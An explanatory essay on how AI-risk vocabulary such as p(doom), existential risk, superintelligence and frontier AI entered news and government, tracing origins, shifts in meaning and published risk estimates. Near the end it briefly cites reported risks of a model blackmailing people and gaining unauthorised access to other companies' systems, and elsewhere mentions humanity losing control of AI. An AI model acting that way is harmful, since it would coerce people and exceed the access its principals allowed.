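# How the AI-risk community's words entered news and government: p(doom), existential risk, AGI, frontier AI, alignment and AI safety

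## The community, its vocabulary and how a word changes meaning

Since about 2023, journalists, legislators and heads of government have taken up terms coined or popularised by a small community of people who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). The term *p(doom)* means a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *Existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people over a broad range of tasks, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds them. *Frontier AI* means the most capable models at a given time or, in a competing sense, models capable of severe harm. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and *AI safety* is research and policy to prevent harm from AI. Several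 of these terms now appear in laws, summit declarations and government orders, sometimes with a different meaning from the original.

The word "superintelligence" has changed meaning the most. In the 1990s the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". No such intellect existed at the time. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the US executive branch's name for all AI. For now, the new name has the same legal meaning as the old one, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, that meaning covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. It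 therefore includes programs that suggest films to viewers.

### The AI-risk community

These words came from the "AI-risk community", a label for several overlapping circles with no formal membership. They include internet forums about clear reasoning, the effective altruism movement, and the research and policy groups that treat advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. People in these circles disagree about a great deal, including whether to work for AI companies or try to stop them, and some would reject the label. They share the belief that AI systems more capable than people could do irreversible harm, and that someone should work on the problem before the harm is visible.

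Much of the community grew out of online discussion. In the 1990s Bostrom joined the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically improve human biology and lifespan. According to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, Bostrom later won a small share of a large donation to the University of Oxford and used it to open the institute, usually known as FHI, in 2005. One of his first hires, Anders Sandberg, was a fellow Extropian. In November 2006 FHI started a group blog, Overcoming Bias. The forum LessWrong grew partly out of this blog, according to the institute's own history, Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024).

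Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of AI who had written for Overcoming Bias, launched LessWrong in 2009. Contributors post essays on reasoning, probability and AI, and other users vote and comment on them. Contributors like to state their beliefs as numerical probabilities and to give an idea a short name so that later posts can link to it. They also keep a glossary, shared with the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical research. Its entry on superintelligence, by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala among others, repeats Bostrom's definition, dates it to 1997, and describes the subject as a focus of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

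Effective altruism began with the question of how a person can do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, was one of its founders. He also co-founded Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to causes they judge effective. The movement came to AI through the argument that human extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, so even a small cut in the probability of extinction could be worth more than most other good works. Critics object that nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to act on them. Many effective altruists accepted the argument anyway, and the movement went on to provide much of the money and many of the staff for work on AI risk.

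FHI is important to the history of these words because making concepts was part of its job. Sandberg describes an ethos of finding neglected problems, inventing the "theoretical and conceptual tools" to start work on them, and then handing them to others. The staff also sought out policymakers, entrepreneurs and the general public, where most academics would have written for one another. Its work on AI followed that pattern. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. In January 2011 the institute circulated an early manuscript at a conference where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind was a speaker. The finished book, *Superintelligence*, came out in 2014 and became a bestseller, and in October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies. By then FHI was heading for conflict with its own university,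 Oxford, which froze the institute's hiring in late 2020. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Neither history of the institute is disinterested. Sandberg warns that his account will not be unbiased, and Ough's magazine, *Asterisk*, discloses funding from the foundation that was FHI's biggest donor. The two agree on dates and events, and Ough spends many paragraphs on the institute's administrative failings, but their estimates of how much FHI mattered deserve more caution.

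Other groups outlived FHI or grew out of it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside FHI in 2018, studies policy. The University of Cambridge opened its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised conferences that Sandberg calls influential, in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, does both research and public advocacy.

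Outsiders often confuse the community with scholars of AI ethics, who mostly study harm from systems already in use. In October 2023, as the British government prepared a summit on AI safety, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained that the risks on its agenda were "mostly imaginary". He and others held a fringe event instead, on topics such as policing, workers' rights, education, privacy and the effect of AI on the climate. *Frontier AI* (Making Science Public, 2023) quoted both Stilgoe and the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who pointed to inaccurate and racially prejudiced software in policing, courts, job interviews and airport surveillance, and who held that there is no evidence of an existential threat. Sharkey wanted regulation urgently, as many in the AI-risk community do, but the two sides disagree about which harms it should address. They dispute whether a danger that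 has not yet occurred can justify action now, and the AI-risk side argues that evidence of a catastrophe would arrive too late to be useful. They also dispute whether attention to remote dangers takes attention away from present ones, as Sharkey believes, though neither side has done much more than assert its view on this.

The line between the community and the AI companies is harder to draw. Hassabis ran one of the companies when he spoke at FHI's conference. Sam Altman, who later became chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that *Superintelligence* was the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI, and Elon Musk praised the book and then gave FHI money. Jan Leike went from FHI to lead alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to its rival Anthropic. But the companies build the systems, sell them and lobby over the rules for them, so their executives have interests that a philosophy institute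 never had. An executive who warns of superintelligence may be voicing a fear he picked up in these circles, advertising the power of his product, or both, and we can't tell which from the word alone.

### Four things that happen to a borrowed term

When outsiders adopt a specialist group's term, its meaning can change in four ways. Linguists call the simplest two *narrowing* and *broadening*. Narrowing leaves a word covering fewer things than before. Old English *hund* meant any dog, and its descendant *hound* now means a hunting dog. *Dog* is an example of broadening, since it seems to have started as the name of one powerful breed and now covers all breeds.

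*Dilution* is broadening that loses the feature for which people coined the term. *Gaslighting* comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, in which a husband tries to convince his wife that she is losing her mind. The word was useful because it picked out one particular cruelty, making a person distrust her own senses. Many people now use it for any lie or annoying disagreement, so anyone who wants to talk about the original cruelty has to explain it from the beginning. *Dog* lost no such feature when it broadened. To tell dilution from ordinary broadening, one has to know why people wanted the word.

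*Replacement by a legal definition* happens when a legislature or an agency takes a word from common speech and attaches a test to it. In the 1940s, organic farming was the cause of a few growers and writers who thought of a farm as a living whole. Since 2002, the US Department of Agriculture has controlled who may sell food as organic in the United States, largely through rules on the substances and methods a farm may use. The legal sense can be wider than the original, because it includes an enormous commercial farm that follows the rules, and also narrower, because it excludes a smallholder who shares the old ideal but uses one forbidden spray. The legal definition binds only where the law applies, and shoppers still use the word as they please.

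More than one of these changes can happen at once. The American renaming of AI broadened "superintelligence" to cover ordinary software, dropped the comparison with the best human brains, which was Bostrom's whole reason for wanting the word, and tied the new meaning to a statute. A change can also be useful, since a judge can apply a legal test but could do very little with most philosophers' definitions.

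### Tracing a word, and the limits of a trace

To trace a term from the community into wider use, researchers first look for its first attestation, the earliest known written use. This is easier for the AI-risk community than for most groups because forum posts carry dates and mostly stay online. Researchers then find when newspapers took up the term and in what sense, usually by searching the text of news publications in a commercial database such as Nexis. Finally, they check official texts such as statutes, executive orders and summit declarations, which are the firmest evidence because they have a date and often a definition.

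The blog Making Science Public tried to trace the origin of *frontier AI*. Stilgoe had written that OpenAI coined the term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI-risk researcher who had once worked at FHI, asked for a source and said the first proper definition he could find was in a 2023 paper with a few co-authors from OpenAI and most from elsewhere. The blogger first checked the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which had no entry for the phrase but did have one for *frontier* as an adjective, with a 1955 example about guided missiles. A Nexis search returned hundreds of false hits because it also matched articles about AI as the "next" or "final" frontier. The phrase itself appeared from about 2018, quite often in Chinese news sources and in a neutral sense, for advanced research. Scopus, an index of scholarly articles, gave nine results, the earliest a 2019 article on medicine by Chinese authors. The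 blogger then went to the 2023 paper, which tied the phrase to danger, without examining the years between. The search therefore shows that the meaning changed, but not when or who changed it.

Its findings also need care because the first written use of a phrase shows only that the phrase existed by that date. Much of the AI-risk community's early talk took place on mailing lists, at workshops and in FHI's office, which a news database does not cover. An early use may also be unrelated to a later one. *China Daily* quoted a Chinese minister on "frontier AI-related science issues" in March 2018, but the phrase that British officials adopted five years later may have had nothing to do with him.

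Another weakness of counting words is that a count does not show what the words mean. A patient reader can weed out the false hits in Nexis, but the renaming of AI creates a worse problem. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that sets technical standards, has already given notice that it is changing the wording of its communications, and other agencies have the same instruction. Counts of "Super Intelligence" in federal documents will rise steeply from October 2026, but the rise will show almost nothing about how many officials have Bostrom's idea in mind.

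Shared wording can be better evidence of influence. On 10 July 2023 three authors published a definition of frontier AI models on GovAI's website. That September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and explained the new name with a definition that matches GovAI's for twenty consecutive words. A match that long isn't chance, so the text must have passed from one to the other or come to both from a common source. The match doesn't show whether an official found the definition online, one of its authors supplied it, or a company recommended it to both. Nor does it show whether the officials who used the sentence shared its authors' fears or just needed a definition quickly. Only letters, minutes or the testimony of the people involved could answer these questions.

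Tracing only the terms that reached newspapers and governments can also mislead, because it makes the community look more influential than a complete list of its coinages would. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, for example, proposed a rule called *maxipok*, short for maximising the probability of an okay outcome, and sorted disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Journalists took up "existential risk" but not the other terms.

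## p(doom): from a forum comment to council hearings

The term "p(doom)" has spread much further outside the community than *maxipok* or Bostrom's terms "shriek" and "whimper", though no philosopher proposed it and no paper defined it. The notation comes from mathematics, where p(X) is the probability of an event X. In September 2026 Tim Harford, an economist who writes a column for the *Financial Times*, called the term "suddenly mainstream", seventeen years after its first known appearance.

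### A sceptic's joke

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer, left on LessWrong on 25 May 2009. L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Toronto, cites the *New York Times* in tracing the term to a Boston programmer that year, and credits Yudkowsky with making it popular. In 2010, Tyler used the term to criticise the AI-risk community, which now uses it itself. He warned that anyone interested in "p(DOOM)" would do badly to consult a "DOOM-mongering organisation" that wanted their dollars to save the world. He meant the institute now called MIRI, which he thought had a financial reason to exaggerate. LessWrong's readers voted the comment down to minus four.

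Community members later tried to trace the term from Tyler to the present and found no use of it between 2010 and late 2021, when Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, used it in a published discussion with MIRI's staff. Either Shah came up with it independently or people had been using it in private.

The term p(doom) reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned about the technology. Reporters learned that AI researchers had been asking one another for their p(doom), half as a joke. That July the Australian broadcaster ABC described the question as a dark in-joke that had turned serious, and *Fast Company* offered to help readers calculate their own. On 6 December Kevin Roose wrote about the term in the *New York Times*. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection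 and competition regulator, put her p(doom) at about 15%. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records.

On the day of Roose's article, Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held the eighth of nine closed-door forums on AI. He thought ordinary committee hearings were inadequate for the subject, as Miller (2023) noted in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, set aside an hour for the long-term risks of AI and an hour for solutions. MIRI (2023) recorded the forum's official title on its blog as "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". According to Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023), the participants included a trade-union official, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Malo Bourgon, the chief executive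 of MIRI, which Tyler had told people thirteen years earlier not to ask about doom. Schumer told reporters that the panel had been calmer than the public warnings, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. The guest list is evidence that the community had reached the Senate. The title is weaker evidence that its vocabulary had, because "doomsday" is a very old English word.

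### One person, five answers

By this time people on LessWrong were complaining about the term. In January 2024 a contributor urged everyone worried about AI to stop using it, partly because two people comparing their numbers may be answering different questions without noticing. They may have different time spans in mind, or one may be assuming that somebody builds a superintelligence while the other allows for the chance that nobody does. They may also disagree on whether "doom" means only that everyone dies or also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them, which Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes.

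Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that someone builds a superintelligence by 2035 and a 70% chance by 2100. If someone does, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone and a further 30% chance that people survive but permanently lose control. For simplicity, suppose also that any disaster comes soon after the superintelligence, and that the 10% and 30% don't depend on when it is built.

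| What the questioner means by "doom" | Working | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies by 2035 | 20% × 10% | 2% |
| Everyone dies by 2100 | 70% × 10% | 7% |
| Everyone dies, if someone builds a superintelligence | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone dies or people lose control for good, by 2100 | 70% × (10% + 30%) | 28% |
| Everyone dies or people lose control for good, if someone builds a superintelligence | 10% + 30% | 40% |

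All five answers are truthful and come from the same beliefs. A journalist could make her seem fairly calm or terrified by choosing which one to quote, and on a list of p(doom)s her 40% would appear beside the 40% of someone who expects everyone to be dead by 2035.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote in April 2023 that he saw roughly a 50% chance of humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His estimate was conditional on someone building the AI, and it included futures in which people are still alive. Within a week, the *Independent* reported in a headline that a "ChatGPT creator" gave a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom". The podcaster Lex Fridman gives a p(doom) of 10%, which he says covers the whole of the future.

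Speakers also differ over whether to count other people's opinions. In June 2024 Hinton said that his own impression put the risk above 50%, but that he would say 10 to 20% after allowing for the views of people who disagreed with him. The first figure is more useful for averaging the opinions of many experts, because the second already includes other experts' views, but the second is a better guide to what Hinton would bet on. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gives the higher figure.

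### What the estimates measure

The best-known low estimate comes from a forecasting tournament whose results the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, published in 2023. The tournament recruited 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events months or a few years ahead. They put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the chance that it kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2.1%. AI specialists in the same tournament put the chance of extinction at about 3%. The Irish Times compared the low numbers with those of nine other forecasters, who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. Part of the gap arises because the nine were asked about a period that was a century longer and an outcome that some people could survive, but these differences probably don't explain all of it.

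To find out why people disagreed so much, the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried specialists in April and May 2023, and had them read, forecast and argue online for eight weeks. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 0.12% and the worried group's was about 20%, and the discussion did little to close the gap. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the worried participants, so the 20% isn't a consensus of experts. A participant in the earlier tournament said the argument there had at least taught him that the main disagreement was over whether AI would transform the world this century at all. If he was right, some of the very low forecasts don't reliably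 show how dangerous the forecasters think a superintelligence would be.

AI researchers at large fall between the two groups. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of them how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 14.4%. The question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so the 5% isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

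A 10% estimate can refer to something far milder than extinction. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project that catalogues AI risks, found that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years without further safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. One very bad cyberattack might cost $100 billion without causing extinction.

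Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton, is one of the few famous people who have explained how they reached their estimates. In July 2023 he said he saw about a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. He started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn those abilities against humanity. Multiplying those two probabilities gives more than 25%, so he must have allowed for other factors too. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes far short of extinction. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that their estimates are above zero. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, put the risk below 0.01%,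 which he thought less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95%.

### The alarm of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the early stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. In posts on X, reproduced at length in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", but gave no probability.

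Minutes later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for a superintelligence. He also said that the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying there was no risk of extinction right now, as International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reported.

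Coxon's warning had 164.8 million views when Tom's Guide explained p(doom) to its readers in *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that developers believed AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" within a few years, and that senior employees were generally the most worried. Anthropic declined to comment. In a risk assessment the month before, it had judged the danger from its models low, though with less confidence than earlier. These details come from International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, which also quotes Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations. She was shocked but thought some of the messaging could be marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon had denied in his post that it was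 a stunt, and since he had resigned, he had less to gain from a share sale than Anthropic did, unless he kept his stock.

The two researchers had named different periods. "The end of the decade" is about 2030, while "within the next decade", counted from September 2026, runs to 2036. Several outlets treated them as the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period for the danger of more than 10% as "this decade" in its summary and as the next decade in the article itself. A columnist at The Irish Times turned Hubinger's figure into a more than 10% chance of everyone dying before the next football World Cup, in 2030, credited it to a "whistleblower", and calculated that humanity had an almost 90% chance of still existing by 2030. Hubinger didn't say how his 10% was distributed over the ten years, but if it were spread evenly, only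 three or four percentage points would fall before the end of the decade.

Other changes were smaller. L'Express attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon. CBS News' headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave no time span and combined a probability with "could", so a reader might think Hubinger meant a 10% chance that this is possible, when he meant a 10% chance that it will happen. A month later, CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* said Coxon "previously said AI could destroy humanity by 2030", presenting his colleagues' belief as his own claim.

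News coverage also made Hinton's estimate sound more certain. He told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that nobody knew how to estimate it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). NDTV reported him as saying that there is a 10% chance.

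Most of these errors made the danger seem nearer or the speaker more certain, but they come from a handful of articles, and other reporters got it right. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, kept the two men's claims separate. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that the 10% was a personal view and that Anthropic had adopted no such figure. Politicians reacted within days. The Indian Express reported that President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, while members of both parties called for new rules.

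### The council asks for a number

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on AI, with ten bills before it. Coxon testified that on the current path it was "more likely than not" that humanity loses control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. His phrase implies a probability above 50% for loss of control, but he still had not given a probability for extinction.

The council's speaker, Julie Menin, then asked officials from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know. She added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable", and that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Menin called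 the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer replied that what mattered was the commitment to safety, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Menin concluded that no company there could quantify the risk and called the answers "troubling at best", according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026).

Menin had asked for a p(doom) without using the term, and her question was vague in the same ways. She gave no date and did not say what would count as a catastrophe. An honest official could have answered 0.1% or 50%, depending on how they interpreted the question.

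Dwyer's first answer was better than Menin allowed. If 1% is already too much, a company doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 1% or 20% before it acts. But the rule Dwyer stated still depends on probability. Having an "extremely strong case" that people can control a model means being very confident that they won't lose control of it, and someone at OpenAI must decide how much confidence is enough. A useful follow-up would have been to ask what level of risk OpenAI accepts and who signs off on it. Her second answer offered only the company's good intentions. Kevin Dugan of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Menin also asked about Altman's remark that the world should accept some bad things happening for the sake of the technology's benefits. Dwyer said that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that OpenAI wanted as many people as possible to benefit. Again, she didn't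 say how much risk was acceptable.

### Is the number worth having?

Harford doubts that trading p(doom)s is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI, and suspects that it may be a way to avoid one. He starts from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous. Tetlock found that pundits made vague predictions and nobody held them to account, so he made forecasters name a measurable event and a deadline, then waited to see who was right. This method can't test a prediction that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to check it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, goes further in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, and says that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove.

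Hubinger's forecast does fail that test. If we are all still here in 2036, he can say that he gave that outcome a 90% chance. A single forecast of a 10% chance of rain has the same problem, but a weather forecaster makes thousands of them, and anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked that way. A partial solution is to forecast smaller disasters, which would leave people alive to check the results. Tetlock is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems estimate the chances of AI disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. If the smaller disasters happen more often than forecast, that would be a reason to distrust the low estimates for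 the largest ones.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by what people want. She argues that the estimates vary so widely because nobody knows the answer. She also thinks fear makes things worse, since frightened people may freeze or hand power to whoever promises safety. She may be right about fear, but that claim is also a prediction, and she offers little evidence for it. The spread of the estimates is better evidence for her case. When serious people's answers run from 0.01% to 95%, their average doesn't deserve much trust.

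Some of the sharpest criticism of p(doom) comes from people who think the danger is real. In 2024 a LessWrong contributor who wanted to drop the term said it had become a sign of membership and an easy target for outsiders. He also said that explicit probabilities sound odd to most people, so adding one to a claim they already find odd gives them another reason to stop listening. He pointed out that people who warned about climate change and nuclear war had mostly kept their probabilities for academic work. With a general audience, he would talk plainly about gambling with our lives on an unproven technology. Coxon used nearly those words in 2026, with no percentage, and reached an enormous audience. But many headlines used Hubinger's percentage, so the evidence on what catches the public's attention is mixed.

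Another contributor objects that a single probability leaves out how the future depends on what people decide. A husband who tells his wife that he sees an 8% chance of divorce within five years may raise the chance by telling her. Someone might also have a low p(doom) only because they expect frightened governments to slow AI down, and a government that hears the low number may decide it doesn't need to. This seems the most serious objection to using p(doom) in public life. A simple remedy is to ask for two numbers, one if companies carry on as they are and one if they slow down, but this has not caught on.

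The defenders reasonably reply that people who don't give a number tend to use vague words to avoid committing themselves. A researcher who thinks his children will probably die because of AI and one who is mildly uneasy may both call the risk "high", but they would have to give different figures. The host of *Doom Debates*, an interview show that asks its guests for a p(doom), concedes that there is little point in arguing over whether the figure is 30% or 70%. But he says that more than a third of his guests answer outside the range of 10 to 90% or dispute the idea of such a probability, and that their views on policy often follow from this. He cites a debate in which the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, answered above 90% and his opponent, the policy analyst Dean Ball, answered below 0.1%. He thinks their answers made it clear why they wanted such different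 laws.

So giving a number does commit a forecaster to something, provided that somebody defines the question first. Hubinger specified the event, the period and whose opinion it was, yet parts of the press dropped the period within days. How useful the commitment is depends on the decision. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closest to the truth, and 0.38% of today's 8.3 billion people is about 31 million deaths, though this figure multiplies a guess by a population. That would justify a good deal of inspection and testing, but not obviously a worldwide ban on more capable systems, which might itself lead to deaths if it delayed new medicines. Anyone who shared Tegmark's 90% would think the ban well worth that risk.

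## Existential risk: from a philosopher's definition to headlines

Bostrom defined existential risk in print seven years before Tyler's comment on LessWrong. Politicians and journalists mostly took up the phrase without his definition, and so did many of the people who study such risks.

### What Bostrom meant

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how severely (endurable or terminal). A car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, with an outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

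The second half of that definition covers futures in which people survive but the damage is permanent. A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, would be endurable on Bostrom's scheme, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. He also excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Of the four kinds of disaster he listed, only "bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never gains the far greater abilities that Bostrom thinks technology could provide.

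In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) explained why permanence matters so much to him, using the argument about future generations that drew effective altruists to AI. He quoted the philosopher Derek Parfit, who saw a much bigger difference between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone than between peace and the first war. Bostrom calculated that if a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, there could be at least ten million billion future lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives on average. Anyone who denies that people who will never be born can lose something will reject this sum, but it explains why his definition includes permanent ruin as well as extinction. If the loss lies in the missing future, a world that survives but stays ruined forever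 loses nearly as much as one where everyone dies.

The 2013 paper therefore listed three classes besides extinction. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never comes close to the most advanced technology possible. In "flawed realisation", it reaches that technology but in a dismal form that nobody can repair. In "subsequent ruination", it gets there in good shape and then loses everything. A stable world government that permanently froze technology slightly above its present level would count as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone were comfortable, though most people wouldn't call that a catastrophe. Bostrom used "humanity" for any intelligent life that began on Earth, so the disappearance of our species might not count if our descendants had changed themselves into something else.

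In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave a shorter definition of an existential risk, as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Maheshwari's review of the book, described two ways this could happen, extinction and a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover. Ord's other example was an inescapable dystopia. His definition is easier to remember than Bostrom's and leaves more open, since people disagree about what humanity's potential is.

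Community members often shorten "existential risk" to "x-risk", which a newcomer could easily take to mean "extinction risk". The Alignment Forum's glossary entry, *Existential risk*, keeps the wide sense and gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example alongside extinction. The narrowing that readers now meet in newspapers began among specialists, many of whom had already dropped the wide sense. Bostrom complained in 2013 that most discussion had covered only extinction. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay published by a think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, made the same observation about the literature. It quoted the Cambridge centre's website, which then defined an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species".

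### A senator, a sentence and a speech

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. Blumenthal quoted Altman as having called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to "the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal said was his own biggest nightmare. But Altman wrote the line in a 2015 blog post, where he clearly meant human extinction. He wrote there that an engineered virus was a more likely danger than superhuman AI, but probably wouldn't kill every human.

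Altman answered the question about jobs without correcting the senator, and said he was optimistic. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", a much vaguer phrase than the words Blumenthal had quoted back to him.

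Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. A senator could not mistake "extinction" for unemployment, and the *New York Times* used the phrase "risk of extinction" in its headline that day. The statement was clear, but it left out futures in which people survive and permanently lose control. Some of the signatories worried about those futures too, but newspaper readers could not tell that from the statement.

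Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, applied the word "existential" more broadly in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023. She began with cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger millions of people. People call these the existential threats of AI, she said, because they could endanger the existence of humanity. She then described harms to individuals: an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father in prison because facial recognition picked out the wrong man. In each case she asked whether the harm was not existential for the person or the family.

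Harris was making a point about priorities, and her audience knew it. She kept the severity in Bostrom's definition but dropped the requirement that the harm affect all of humanity. Her examples fit the box in Bostrom's grid for personal, terminal harms, where he put a lifetime prison sentence, but he didn't call those harms existential. She used the term more loosely in her opening, because humanity would recover from the use of a weapon that killed millions, even though it would be among the worst events in history.

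### What newspapers mean by "existential"

Writers who use "existential" to mean only extinction are using it more narrowly than Bostrom did. On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that "existential AI fears" had spread beyond specialists, and the fear it described was human extinction. This is now the most common meaning in articles about AI companies. It leaves out part of Bostrom's idea but keeps the gravest part.

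A second group of writers uses "existential risk" for any very large disaster. In October 2026 CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put several of the company's warnings under the heading "Existential risks", including blackmail by a model, unauthorised access to other companies' systems, and criminals who use AI for cyberattacks. These are serious, but people could recover from nearly all of them. This use dilutes the term, which Bostrom coined to separate disasters with no recovery from the rest.

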